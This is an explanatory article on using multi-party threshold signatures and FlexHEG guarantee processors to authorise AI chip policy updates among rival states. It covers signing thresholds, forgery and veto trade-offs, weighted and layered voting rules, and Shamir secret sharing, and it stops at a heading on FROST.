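# Multi-party threshold signatures for authorizing AI chip policy updates among rival states

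## Chip policies and why one state's signature is not enough

Developers train large AI models in data centres on thousands of AI chips, which are processors specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks. Because only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips, researchers have proposed treaties that use the chips themselves to enforce agreed limits on states. Each chip would carry a *policy*, a set of rules for which computations it may run, and a protected processor beside the chip would enforce it. Agreed limits go out of date, so the policy must be replaceable, and someone must authorise each replacement. Under a multi-party signing rule, the chip accepts a new policy only if enough of the treaty's *parties* (states or blocs of states that hold a signing key) have signed it. The parties can implement this rule with a threshold signature, which several key holders produce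 jointly, or with separate signatures from each party.

A treaty might cap any single training run at 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) described that figure as the emerging standard for extra regulatory scrutiny, meant to rise over time so that it would affect only a few frontier systems. It would have to rise fast, because *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a doubling time of about six months for the computation behind frontier models, or a factor of ten in twenty months. The parties may also want to lower the cap, because better algorithms achieve the same capability with less computation, and a cap that once kept dangerous models out of reach may stop doing so.

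Once the parties agree on a new number, it has to reach every chip under the treaty. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, 1.12 million of which Epoch attributes to China. Some of the chips under a treaty would sit in data centres with no internet connection, and some of their operators would much prefer to keep the old number. Each chip must therefore be able to verify, without contacting anyone, that the file it receives is the policy the parties agreed on.

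### Keys, signatures and the guarantee processor

The policy arrives as firmware, the low-level software inside a device that controls its hardware. Digital signatures show who approved it. A signer generates two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have and a manufacturer can build into a chip. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature for a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message, but nobody without the private key can feasibly produce a signature that passes this check.

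In practice, the party signs a hash of the firmware, a short fingerprint that a standard function computes from the whole file. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and if the function is sound, nobody can feasibly construct two files with the same hash. If *P* is the policy, *H* is the hash function, and *sk* and *pk* are a party's private and public keys, the party computes σ = Sign(*sk*, *H*(*P*)), and the chip accepts that party's approval if Verify(*pk*, *H*(*P*), σ) succeeds.

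Chips on the market already do something like this with one signer. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has keys fused into it at manufacture and verifies signed firmware when it starts up, according to a report by the research organisation RAND that Ansari cites. A multi-party rule repeats this check, or an equivalent, for several signers. The chip requires approval from at least *m* of *n* parties, and the treaty sets both numbers.

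All of this depends on the circuit that does the checking, and the most developed proposal for one is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a *guarantee processor* placed between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can access all data and instructions going in and out. It checks signatures on new firmware and can block the AI chip from running a computation that the policy forbids. Both processors sit in a tamper-resistant enclosure. If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a mechanism that erases the secrets inside and, optionally, blows enough microscopic fuses to permanently disable the AI chip.

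Enclosures of this kind exist for small cryptographic devices. According to *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), the interim report that preceded the 2025 series, IBM and Private Machines sell enclosures with the highest US government rating for hardware security. AI chips give off far more heat, so the enclosures would need modification. The interim report leaves open whether a state's laboratories could defeat even the best of them.

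### What a lone signer could do

In ordinary commerce, it makes sense for the manufacturer alone to sign firmware. The manufacturer and the buyer both want bugs fixed, and a buyer who distrusts the manufacturer can buy elsewhere. Now suppose the treaty covers two rival blocs, A and B, and the manufacturer is in bloc A and subject to its laws.

Bloc A could loosen the rules for itself. Its government could order the company to sign a second version of the firmware with the cap at 10²⁸ FLOP, then install that version only in its own data centres. The signature would be valid. Bloc B would never receive the file and would have no particular reason to know it exists, unless A's chips had to report what firmware they run.

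Bloc A could also use the key against B's chips. It could sign a policy with a cap near zero and send it to B as a routine update, though B's operators could decline to install it if updates are optional. If chips need a fresh signature every few months to keep running, A could instead stop signing, and B's data centres would shut down when the current authorisation expired. Ansari says the main objection to remote disablement is political rather than technical, because it gives one holder geopolitical leverage that many states will not accept.

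If each bloc holds the key for its own chips, it can raise its own cap whenever it likes, and the treaty again relies on promises. If a neutral body holds the key, both blocs have to trust it with the power to switch off their most valuable computing equipment. Petrie and colleagues, in the 2025 report, think it extremely difficult to find or create an institution that all major powers would trust to that degree. Their proposal is meant to substitute for such an institution. No party can produce a valid policy alone, so A cannot quietly exempt itself or impose a crippling policy on B.

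A drawback of joint signing is that a proposal everyone needs can fail because too few parties will sign it. The power to withhold a signature also remains, but it moves from one manufacturer to any group of parties large enough to block a quorum, which is any set of parties big enough to satisfy the signing rule.

### Reporting and enforcing

How much any of this matters depends on what the treaty asks the chips to do.

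In one kind of agreement, the chips report on training runs but do not block them, so only the prospect of getting caught deters a forbidden run. The guarantee processor counts the computation used to train a model and signs a statement about it with its own key, for example that the model took less than a stated number of FLOP. The statement need not reveal the exact figure or anything about the model's design. Other states read it and decide how to respond.

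Optional updates are enough here, as Petrie and colleagues pointed out in 2024, because each statement identifies the rules it refers to. If an operator skips the latest update, its statements visibly refer to the old rules. It seems to follow that a reporting agreement could work without a joint signature on firmware. Each state could keep its own list of hashes for firmware it has inspected and trusts, and disregard statements from chips running anything else. A lone signer in bloc A could still write dishonest firmware, but B would see an unfamiliar hash and could disregard the statements.

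Agreements that enforce a policy work differently, because the guarantee processor blocks a prohibited run before it happens. This only works if the chip holds the current policy, and an operator facing a tighter cap has a strong reason not to install it. The 2024 design therefore requires the chip to periodically receive either new firmware or a licence that names the lowest firmware version still allowed. If neither arrives, or the firmware is older than the licence permits, the guarantee processor stops the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues suggest an interval of about three months, so an unwilling operator could delay a new rule by roughly that long. The licence can be delivered by any channel, including a memory stick, so the scheme works in a data centre with no network connection.

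If chips only report, a corrupt signer can damage the quality of the evidence. The signing rule becomes central to the agreement once chips enforce policies that expire, because whoever controls the signatures then decides what every chip may do and whether it runs at all. Petrie and his co-authors recognized that someone could use compulsory updates to force arbitrarily restrictive rules on chip owners. They suggest requiring a quorum of signers and giving each chip a minimal built-in policy to which it may always return.

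Enforcement demands much more of states than reporting does. The FlexHEG proposal's case for accepting it rests on situations where punishment after the fact doesn't work. A terrorist group may not care about punishment, and a powerful state may be able to withstand it. The proposal also raises the possibility that a single violation could do irreversible harm or make the violator too strong to punish. The strength of this argument depends on how dangerous one expects a single training run to be, and people who think the danger is modest will probably find reporting sufficient.

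Proposals for AI treaties often include enforcement mechanisms. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four include kill switches, four require an authority's approval before certain training runs, and three use offline licensing, in which firmware requires a periodically renewed authorisation. The comparison has no category for who would hold the keys to these mechanisms, though that is likely to be one of the first things a state deciding whether to join would want to know.

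### How the proposal developed

By 2024, several researchers had suggested that rival states share cryptographic control over AI training. Ansari traces the idea to two works, one by Sastry and colleagues on governing computing power and one by Belfield, who proposed that large training runs require cryptographic approval from all parties before they begin. Ansari compares this to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons. In both works, the parties would approve individual runs.

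The FlexHEG interim report of August 2024 applied joint approval to the rules instead. It used a concept from David "davidad" Dalrymple, one of its four authors, who was then at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The guarantee processor, which the interim report calls a secure processor, would accept firmware only with signatures from *k* of *n* authorised parties, and each update could change the list of parties and the number of signatures required. The report's list of open problems includes what happens if someone steals or deletes a private key, which signature algorithms to use, and what follows from letting the set of signers change.

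ARIA then commissioned the three-part series of April 2025. The first part widened the idea by making enforcement of a policy optional and allowing anyone from the chip's owner up to "a quorum of states" to set one. This was partly a retreat. According to Ansari, the authors had come to think their original vision, in which chips check compliance fully automatically, was unlikely to be feasible, in part because states would see it as a violation of their sovereignty. The second part covers the engineering. The third, Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, deals with relations between states, and its appendix on approvers, supermajorities and vetoes is the closest thing in print to a constitution for chip policies. Petrie separately published a design for off-switches that would spread thousands of tiny licence-checking circuits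 across the chip.

Later work tends to take such keys for granted. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) models a community that votes on how much computation a deployed AI agent may use, and a signed licence carries the decision to the hardware. The paper says that whoever holds the signing key "is the governance authority", and suggests that the holder could be a regulator, an escrow agent, or a group of stakeholder representatives of whom a threshold must agree. Its setting is a city or a cooperative, and it explicitly excludes catastrophic or irreversible harms. It explains very clearly why key custody matters, but it doesn't advance a design for rival states.

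### The position in December 2026

No chip on sale is known to require signatures from several states, and no known law or treaty demands such a chip. Ansari's April 2026 survey, the best on readiness, rates twenty hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". It gives multi-party cryptographic control of training runs the lowest rating. Ansari found no prototype and lists four unsolved problems: how to manage keys, how to choose signatories, what to do when a signatory fails to respond, and the delay that joint approval would add to starting a run.

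That rating is for approving individual training runs. Signing a policy every few months is easier in one respect, since a delay of hours or even days hardly matters, but the other gaps still apply in full. Ansari places FlexHEG and hardware off-switches one step higher, at "requires R&D", a category for mechanisms that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. The FlexHEG team started on a proof of concept in 2024, using off-the-shelf parts at under $5,000 a unit, but did not intend it to meet the full security requirements.

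On-chip mechanisms would also take years to deploy. Ansari quotes an estimate of 18 months to four years for leading chip firms to develop them, and a further four years for the chips to spread widely enough. On those figures, if work began today, the chips would be widespread enough between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Until then, most of the chips in Epoch's count would need another form of control, such as on-site inspectors.

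The legislation now advancing would give the decision to one government. The US Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips, in order to catch smuggling to China. Under the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would choose the mechanism and have to impose it within a year of enactment. In mid-November, senators were considering the bill and two other chip-security measures for the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review.

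Pressure to act has grown since then. PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access* (2026) describes a scandal surrounding Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that has stirred debate over whether Washington does enough to keep advanced chips out of China. On December 3, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a set of bills restricting chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

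China has already treated such ideas as a security risk. On July 31, 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia planned to sell in China. The fear, Fortune (2025) reported, was that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. The regulator tied its concern to a US proposal for tracking functions in exported chips, according to Reuters' *Nvidia denies backdoor risks in H20 AI chip amid China's cybersecurity concerns* (2025). In its notice, which appears in English in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's remote-shutdown technology was already mature.

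Nvidia wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". In November 2026 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him in private that they could implement the bill's tracking measures. According to Foster's account, as reported by Newsroom America, they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Both statements can be true, because Nvidia could be able to build a tracking function without having hidden one in its products. But a regulator in Beijing may not be reassured, because Nvidia also signs the firmware and is subject to US law.

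A multi-party signing rule would address part of that worry, because every chip would reject a shutdown order signed only by American key holders. FlexHEG also differs from the kind of kill switch Nvidia was objecting to, which works remotely and without the user's knowledge. With FlexHEG, the owner can inspect each update, and the device sends nothing out without permission. It would still be a kill switch of a sort, because if a chip stops when its policy expires, other states can act together to stop it.

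The rule does not protect against a back door in the guarantee processor itself, since a hidden circuit could bypass the signature check. Aarne and Petrie cite the long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, and warn that one bloc could exploit deliberate flaws in a licence mechanism to restrict the other's chips. One of their proposals is a joint design in which engineers from both sides justify every choice. Another is to pass everything through two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and lock the device if their outputs disagree.

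Factories also need monitoring, and one proposal is to pull finished devices at random for extensive testing. If inspectors test one device in a thousand, the chance of catching at least one of *n* compromised chips is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is 63 per cent for a batch of 1,000 but under 10 per cent for a batch of 100. Sampling at this rate therefore offers some protection for a cap on training, because evading the cap would take a large number of compromised chips. It offers very little protection against the theft of a finished model, for which one compromised chip might be enough.

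## How many parties must sign

An *m-of-n rule* requires signatures from at least *m* of the treaty's *n* parties. The choice of *m* determines how many stolen keys it takes to forge an update, how many refusals it takes to block one, and how many parties would have to cheat for two conflicting updates to both pass.

A thief with *m* keys can produce every approval the chip requires, and a thief with fewer cannot.

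Parties can block an update by refusing to sign if fewer than *m* of the *n* parties remain, which takes at least *n* − *m* + 1 refusals. Forging an update takes *m* stolen keys, so the two numbers add up to *n* + 1 for any *m*. Raising *m* by one means a thief must steal one more key, but blocking an update then takes one fewer refusal.

A party *double signs* if it signs two conflicting updates, for example one that sets the training cap at 10²⁶ FLOP and another that sets it at 10²⁷, each presented as the only successor to the current policy. If both pass, one bloc's chips could run the stricter policy and another bloc's the looser one, all with valid signatures. Each update needs *m* signatures, so passing both takes 2*m*. The *n* parties can supply only *n* signatures without double signing, so at least 2*m* − *n* of them must have signed both. If *m* is half of *n* or less, nobody needs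 to double sign, because two groups with no members in common can each authorise their own policy. So *m* should be at least a majority.

### A treaty with five parties

The table gives these numbers for five parties. The last two columns assume that each party signs a given update with probability 0.9, that a thief obtains each key with probability 0.1, and that what happens to one party doesn't change the odds for the others.

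| Rule | Stolen keys needed to forge | Refusals needed to block | Double signers needed for a conflict | Chance that an update passes | Chance of forgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.991 | 0.0086 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0.919 | 0.0005 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.590 | 0.00001 |

Both probabilities come from the same formula. If each party signs with probability *p*, the chance that at least *m* sign is the sum of C(*n*, *i*) · *p*ⁱ · (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ for every *i* from *m* to *n*, where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* parties out of *n*. For 4 of 5 with *p* = 0.9, the chance that exactly four sign is 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 0.328 and the chance that all five sign is 0.9⁵ = 0.590, for a total of 0.919 when rounded after adding. The forgery calculation uses *p* = 0.1.

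Requiring 5 of 5 parties to sign instead of 3 of 5 makes forgery more than 800 times less likely, but raises the share of updates that fail from under 1 per cent to 41 per cent. If the parties need a new policy every three months, the chance that all four updates in a year succeed is 0.97 under 3 of 5, 0.71 under 4 of 5 and 0.12 under 5 of 5.

Adi Shamir, one of the two cryptographers who introduced such thresholds in 1979, recommended *n* = 2*m* − 1, which for five parties means 3 of 5. His scheme divides a secret key into pieces, and *How to Share a Secret* (Chidera, 2022) explains that this choice lets the owner recover the key even after *m* − 1 of the pieces have been destroyed. This is sensible for a company guarding its own key, where the dangers are loss and theft. Rivals in a treaty must also guard against double signing, and 3 of 5 is weak protection against it. If parties A and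 B sign a loose cap, D and E sign a tight one, and C signs both, then both caps are valid.

With five parties, only a 4-of-5 rule tolerates one misbehaving party of either kind, since a conflict takes three double signers and a block takes two refusals. More generally, suppose the treaty should tolerate up to *f* parties that might refuse or double sign. Updates must still pass without them, so *m* can be at most *n* − *f*. They must also be too few to cause a conflict, so 2*m* − *n* must be greater than *f*. Both conditions can hold only if *n* is greater than 3*f*. The smallest group that can tolerate one such party is therefore four, with a 3-of-4 rule. A treaty among three blocs has too few parties, because one double signer can cause a conflict under 2 of 3 and one refusal can block an update under 3 of 3.

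### Refusals and thefts come in groups

The probabilities in the table are illustrative, and the assumption that states decide independently is probably less accurate than the values 0.9 and 0.1. States refuse a policy because of what it contains, and a cap that hurts one member of an alliance will often hurt the others. Allies also coordinate their votes.

Suppose three of the five parties belong to one alliance and two to another, and each alliance always signs or refuses as a group. Each alliance signs with probability 0.9, so each party is as likely to sign as before. Under 3 of 5, the larger alliance decides alone, and an update passes with probability 0.9. Under 4 of 5 or 5 of 5, both alliances must agree, so an update passes with probability 0.81 under either rule. This is lower than the table's figure for 4 of 5 but well above its figure for 5 of 5 (0.590).

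The 3-of-5 rule also looks much less safe here, because the larger alliance can impose any policy on the smaller one without stealing anything. Giving each state several representatives with separate votes is unlikely to help. Aarne and Petrie expect states would have an incentive to make their representatives vote as a bloc.

Thefts are connected too, because the attackers most capable of stealing a state's key are other states, and some of them will be parties to the treaty. An attacker that is a party already holds one key and needs only *m* − 1 more. If it obtains each of the other four with probability 0.1, its chance of forging an update is 0.052 under 3 of 5, 0.0037 under 4 of 5 and 0.0001 under 5 of 5. These chances are six to ten times the figures in the table. If it also has an ally willing to sign, it needs just one of the three remaining keys under 3 of 5, and its chance rises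 to 0.27.

The parties may also use similar equipment. Aarne and Petrie warn that a software or firmware flaw in the guarantee processor could let an attacker compromise large numbers of devices very quickly. One of their ideas for preventing double signing is to keep each party's private key inside a guarantee processor. The same flaw might then expose several parties' keys at once.

Even a small chance of a shared flaw can account for most of the risk of forgery. Suppose that with probability 0.01 a shared flaw exposes all five keys, while each key's overall chance of theft stays at 0.1. The chance of forgery becomes about 0.0165 under 3 of 5, 0.0103 under 4 of 5 and 0.0100 under 5 of 5. The 5 of 5 figure is a thousand times what it would be if thefts were independent, and raising *m* from four to five now barely reduces the risk. Past a certain point, parties worried about theft gain more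 from keeping the keys in different kinds of device than from demanding more signatures.

### Unequal parties

An *m*-of-*n* rule gives every party the same power, which large states may not accept. The simplest alternative is a weighted vote. Each party has a number of votes, and an update passes if the parties that sign it hold at least *q* of the *W* total votes. A group can therefore block an update by withholding at least *W* − *q* + 1 votes.

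Aarne and Petrie discuss such a system, in which an update needs *k* of *n* votes and states may hold different numbers of them. They write that a major state needs at least *n* − *k* votes to block new rules by itself, but the correct minimum is *n* − *k* + 1. With 100 votes and a threshold of 67, a state with 33 votes cannot block an update because the other 67 are enough to pass it, so it needs 34. People often make this mistake. MDWiki's *Blocking minority* gives 25 per cent as the blocking share in a German limited company, where changing the articles takes a 75 per cent majority, but a holder of exactly 25 per cent leaves the others with the 75 per cent they need. If a state negotiated a treaty for 33 votes, believing they gave it a veto, it would learn otherwise the first time the other states passed an update over its objection.

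Aarne and Petrie think major states would insist on a blocking share, because the rest could otherwise collude against them. A majority might throttle a type of chip that mainly one state uses, or press a leading AI developer to share its technology.

That makes the basis for the weights contentious. Allocating votes in proportion to AI chips would give China about 5.5 per cent of the vote on Epoch AI's count, far too little to block anything under an ordinary supermajority. It would also reward a party for buying more chips before an important vote. As a partial remedy for this timing problem, the comments in docs.rs' *threshold.rs*, part of a library for programs that run on blockchains, advise fixing every voter's weight when a proposal opens. A chip could do something similar by counting votes with the weights in the policy it already holds.

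A small change to the threshold can greatly change who holds power. For example, suppose one strong party has two votes and three others have one vote each. If an update needs three votes, the strong party can pass it with any one of the others, and the other three can pass it without the strong party. Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, uses this same set of winning groups to illustrate rules more general than *m* of *n*. If an update needs four votes, it can't pass without the strong party, since the others have only three votes between them, but the strong party needs two partners instead of one.

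Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, suggested the four-vote version in *Geometric Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes* (1991) for a treaty between the United States and three allies. The United States wants to keep a veto, and the allies want a guarantee that at least two of them must agree. Several of his examples concern the control of nuclear weapons. He also counted the possible rules, assuming that an extra willing signer never turns a yes into a no and treating rules that differ only in the parties' names as the same. There are two for two parties, five for three and twenty for four. Only four of those twenty have the simple form *m* of 4.

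Cryptography places little restriction on which groups of parties can be allowed to authorize an update, so the hard part is getting the parties to agree on the list of groups. Dr. Dobb's recounts that Ito, Saito and Nishizeki showed in 1987 how to share a secret under any rule of this kind. Enforcing the rule is even easier if the chip checks each party's signature separately, because it can then look up whether the signers include one of the permitted groups.

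### Layered rules

Some rules cannot be written as a weighted vote. One is the rule that each side must agree separately, which rival states may find the most natural.

*How to (Really) Share a Secret* (Simmons, 1990) describes a treaty under which a controlled action requires two members of a US team and two members of a Soviet team to agree. If only one Soviet member agrees, the action does not go ahead, even if every American at the site agrees. Simmons calls this kind of scheme compartmented.

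Weighted votes can't enforce a rule that at least two people from each side must sign. Suppose each team has three people, each American has *a* votes, each Russian has *b* votes, and approval takes *q* votes. Two from each side must be enough, so 2*a* + 2*b* ≥ *q*. Three from one side and one from the other must not be enough, so 3*a* + *b* < *q* and *a* + 3*b* < *q*. Adding these last two inequalities gives 4*a* + 4*b* < 2*q*, or 2*a* + 2*b* < *q*, which contradicts the first. Giving members of the same team different numbers of votes leads to the same contradiction, as averaging the votes within each team shows.

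Simmons implemented the rule with secret sharing, in which a secret number unlocks the action and each controller holds a piece of information about it. In his preferred construction, the secret is the sum of two numbers, one for each nation. Each nation's number is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each of that nation's controllers holds one other point on the line.

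A small example uses arithmetic in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 10. Let the US line be *y* = 4 + 3*x* and the Soviet line *y* = 9 + 5*x*. The halves are 4 and 9, and the secret is their sum, 13, which wraps round to 2. The American controllers hold the points (1, 7), (2, 10) and (3, 2). Any two of these points fix the line and reveal the 4. A single point gives no information about the 4, because lines through it can cross the vertical axis at any of the eleven heights. The same is true on the Soviet side. All three Americans and one Soviet controller would therefore know the American half but learn nothing about the Soviet half or the secret. A real system would use far larger numbers.

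Simmons also gave a four-dimensional version, in which the two teams' lines never meet. Together the lines define a three-dimensional space that crosses a publicly known line at one point, and that point is the secret. Each controller has to store four coordinates instead of two, although only one needs to stay secret in either version. Simmons preferred the separate halves because they require less stored information.

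Layering lets each nation choose its own internal rule. In Simmons's example, the United States might accept two generals, three colonels or five lieutenant colonels, with higher ranks able to stand in for lower ones. The Soviet Union might require three members of its general staff to agree unanimously. Under a chip treaty, the outer layer would be the rule among the parties, and the inner layer would be whatever procedure each party uses before it signs. The chip needs to enforce only the outer layer.

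Smaller states could enter a treaty in the same way. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a group of them act as one collective approver, which would give them a stake in an agreement that the major powers otherwise dominate. The group's internal threshold then matters to every party. Suppose the treaty requires unanimity among four parties, one of which is a group of nine small states. If five of the nine must agree before the group signs, five refusals within the group can block an update worldwide. If seven must agree, three refusals are enough.

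The internal threshold must also change with membership. Brian King, a computer scientist who compares threshold signatures to votes in a legislature, notes that democratic bodies keep the threshold at a bare majority as their size changes. A group that grew from nine states to twelve would have to raise its threshold from five to seven. If the threshold stayed at five, two separate sets of five members could sign conflicting updates in the group's name.

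Layered rules can also be built by starting from unanimity. In *A Protocol to Set Up Shared Secret Schemes...*, Ingemarsson and Simmons (1991) note that most schemes need someone to choose the secret and hand out the pieces, but that in international applications the absence of anyone whom all sides trust is closer to the norm than the exception. In their protocol, each participant privately chooses a number, and the secret is the sum of these numbers, so at first every participant is needed to recover it. A participant who trusts certain others may then divide its own number among them so that they can act in its place.

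With three participants, each can split its number between the other two so that the pair can recover it together. Any two can then reconstruct all three numbers, which makes this a 2-of-3 rule. In a group of five rivals, two major powers might delegate nothing and keep their vetoes, while three smaller parties each allow the other two smaller parties to act for them. Each party chooses how much power to give away, and nobody has to design a rule for the whole group in advance. Ingemarsson and Simmons point out that participants can use this method to set up any scheme they would have accepted from a trusted authority.

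### Voting no

In all of these rules a party opposes an update by withholding its signature. Albrecht Beutelspacher's *How to Say "No"* (1989) describes a stronger scheme, built from projective geometry like Simmons's, in which a large enough minority can actively prevent everyone else from reconstructing the key. This matters if a party's approval might be stolen or coerced, because an active no could cancel that approval.

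Simmons doubted that anyone would have a practical use for a scheme in which A and B together can act but A, B and C together cannot. A scheme that allows active objections has this property, since adding a participant can undo an approval.

A more basic obstacle for chips is that many would receive updates offline, from an operator who decides which files to load. If four parties have signed a looser cap and a fifth has signed an objection, an operator who wants the looser cap will deliver the four approvals and leave out the objection. The chip has no way to detect that the objection exists. An objection can therefore block an update reliably only if the chip requires some statement from the objecting party before it accepts any update, and then that party could block the update just as well by staying silent. An explicit objection may still be useful earlier in the process, for example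 when all the parties bring their keys to one room to sign.

### Small changes and full rewrites

Parties that disagree about *m* may be thinking of different kinds of update. Moving the training cap within a range everyone has already accepted is a modest step, while replacing all the code in the guarantee processor could change anything. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, allow for different types of update to require approval from different stakeholders, and for approval to depend on further conditions.

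Banks do the same when they limit how much money each rank of staff may transfer. In one of Simmons's examples, two vice-presidents or three senior tellers can approve an electronic transfer up to a maximum amount.

A policy for a five-party treaty could let any three parties set the cap anywhere between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and require all five for any other change. Using the earlier figures, which assume independence, a change of cap would pass 99 per cent of the time and any other change 59 per cent. A change of cap would also be easier to forge, but a thief with three keys, or three parties determined to harm a rival, could at most push the cap to one end of the range. Because one double signer is enough to create a conflict under 3 of 5, two blocs might end up with different caps, but both caps would be within the range.

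All of this depends on the chip determining for itself which kind of update it has received. If the signers chose the label, three of them could label a complete rewrite as minor. The easiest solution is to restrict what a minor update can contain, perhaps to a single number and the signatures, with no code. The firmware already on the chip would then check that the number falls within the agreed range before storing it.

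A large change could still pass as a small one or as a series of small ones. Suppose the rule limits the size of each step instead of fixing a range for the cap, and lets three of the five parties double the cap every three months. Seven doublings multiply it by 128, so a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would exceed 10²⁸ in under two years without all five parties ever having to agree. A fixed range prevents this drift, but the parties must then renegotiate the range whenever AI development outgrows it.

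Some numbers also have more influence than they appear to. A policy might set a separate cap for each chip model, and lowering one cap could severely restrict the state that relies on that model without affecting the others. Another number might determine how the guarantee processor counts operations in low-precision arithmetic. Halving the count for a common number format has the same effect on a training run in that format as doubling the cap. Before placing any setting in the lower tier, the parties would have to consider what its worst permitted value could do, both alone and in combination with other settings.

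An update can also change the signing rule, and those settings are the most dangerous. If the number of signatures needed for a rewrite were a minor setting, three parties could lower it from five to three and then rewrite the whole policy. So any change to the signing rule, or to the boundary between minor and major updates, must require the highest threshold in the policy.

It would be better still if the chip could check the substance of a change and refuse any policy that singled out a particular state. Aarne and Petrie consider such rules about future rules and find them hard to implement, because ideas like fairness between states are difficult to express in precise technical terms. It is much harder for a computer to check whether new code treats two countries alike than to check that a number lies between two limits.

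They think a ratchet, under which later policies may only be more permissive, is more feasible. Owners then need not fear that an update will impose abusive new restrictions, but the parties can no longer add a restriction when new evidence of danger appears. For many parties, being able to do so would be the main reason to have updates.

A milder version would set different thresholds for tightening and loosening, but the parties may disagree about which should be harder. A government that fears a catastrophic training run will want more protection against loosening, while one that fears its rivals will throttle its data centres will want more against tightening. A range with limits at both ends gives each of them some protection, if they can agree on the limits while they are still talking to each other.

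## One joint signature or several separate ones

Once the parties have settled on *m* and *n*, the chip needs a way to check that at least *m* of the *n* parties have approved a new policy. It can store a public key for each party and count the valid signatures on the policy. Alternatively, it can store one public key and check one threshold signature, which *m* parties produce together from pieces of one private key. Either way, the chip rejects a policy with too few approvals. The choice affects the states more than the chip, because it determines what they must build together, how they sign, and what they can prove afterwards.

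### Counting signatures

The FlexHEG design counts signatures, using a procedure that Petrie and Aarne give in pseudocode (Algorithm 1). Its inputs are the firmware file, a list of signatures labelled with the signers' names, a table of authorized signers and their public keys, and the number of signatures required.

The program hashes the file with SHA-256, a standard hash function, and starts with an empty set of valid signers. It then goes through the signatures one at a time, skipping any whose signer is missing from the table or already in the set. It checks each remaining signature against the signer's public key and adds the signer's name to the set if the check succeeds. The program accepts the file as soon as the set is large enough, and rejects it if the signatures run out first.

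Suppose a chip with a 4-of-5 rule receives a file with six signatures: two copies of A's, one from B, a forgery in C's name, one from D, and one from a state outside the treaty. Only A, B and D count, so the chip rejects the file. If the operator adds C's genuine signature to the end of the list, the chip accepts the file, because the forgery did not put C's name in the set of counted signers.

The duplicate check compares names, not keys, so a party whose public key appears in the table under two names would get two votes. Whoever approves the table therefore has to make sure that no key appears twice. Algorithm 1 also does not check whether a validly signed file is newer than the one already on the chip.

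Algorithm 1 does not use a threshold signature in the strict sense. Each party has its own complete key, and only the chip's code enforces the threshold. *The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization* (Porechna, 2026) calls this kind of arrangement a programmable multisignature. Safe, a widely used type of blockchain account, already protects real money this way, approving a transaction only when enough of its owners have authorized it.

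### Splitting a key into shares

A threshold signature uses a single private key that nobody holds. Each party has a *key share*, usually made with Shamir's scheme, which hides a secret in a line or curve much as Simmons's treaty example did.

The arithmetic is modulo 11, so numbers again wrap round to 0 after 10. To share the secret 7 among three parties so that any two can recover it, a dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*, whose height at *x* = 0 is the secret. The shares are the heights at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16 and reduce to 10, 2 and 5.

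Any two parties can recover the secret by multiplying each share by a weight and adding the results. When parties *i* and *j* take part, party *i*'s weight is *j*/(*j* − *i*). If the first and third parties take part, the first party's weight is 3/2. Dividing by 2 modulo 11 is the same as multiplying by 6, because 2 × 6 = 12, which reduces to 1. The weight is 3 × 6 = 18, which reduces to 7. The third party's weight is 1/(1 − 3) = 1/(−2). Modulo 11, −2 is equivalent to 9, so the weight is 1/9, which is 5 because 9 × 5 = 45 reduces to 1. The weighted sum is 7 × 10 + 5 × 5 = 95, which reduces to the secret, 7.

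As in Simmons's example, one share alone reveals nothing. A rule that needs *m* parties uses a curve with *m* coefficients instead of a line, so a 4-of-5 rule uses a cubic. The weights depend only on which parties take part, so anyone can compute them.

Combining weighted shares to rebuild the key is fine for recovering a lost key, but rivals can't safely use it to sign. Whoever combines the shares ends up with the whole key and can sign any policy alone from then on.

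### How FROST signs without assembling the key

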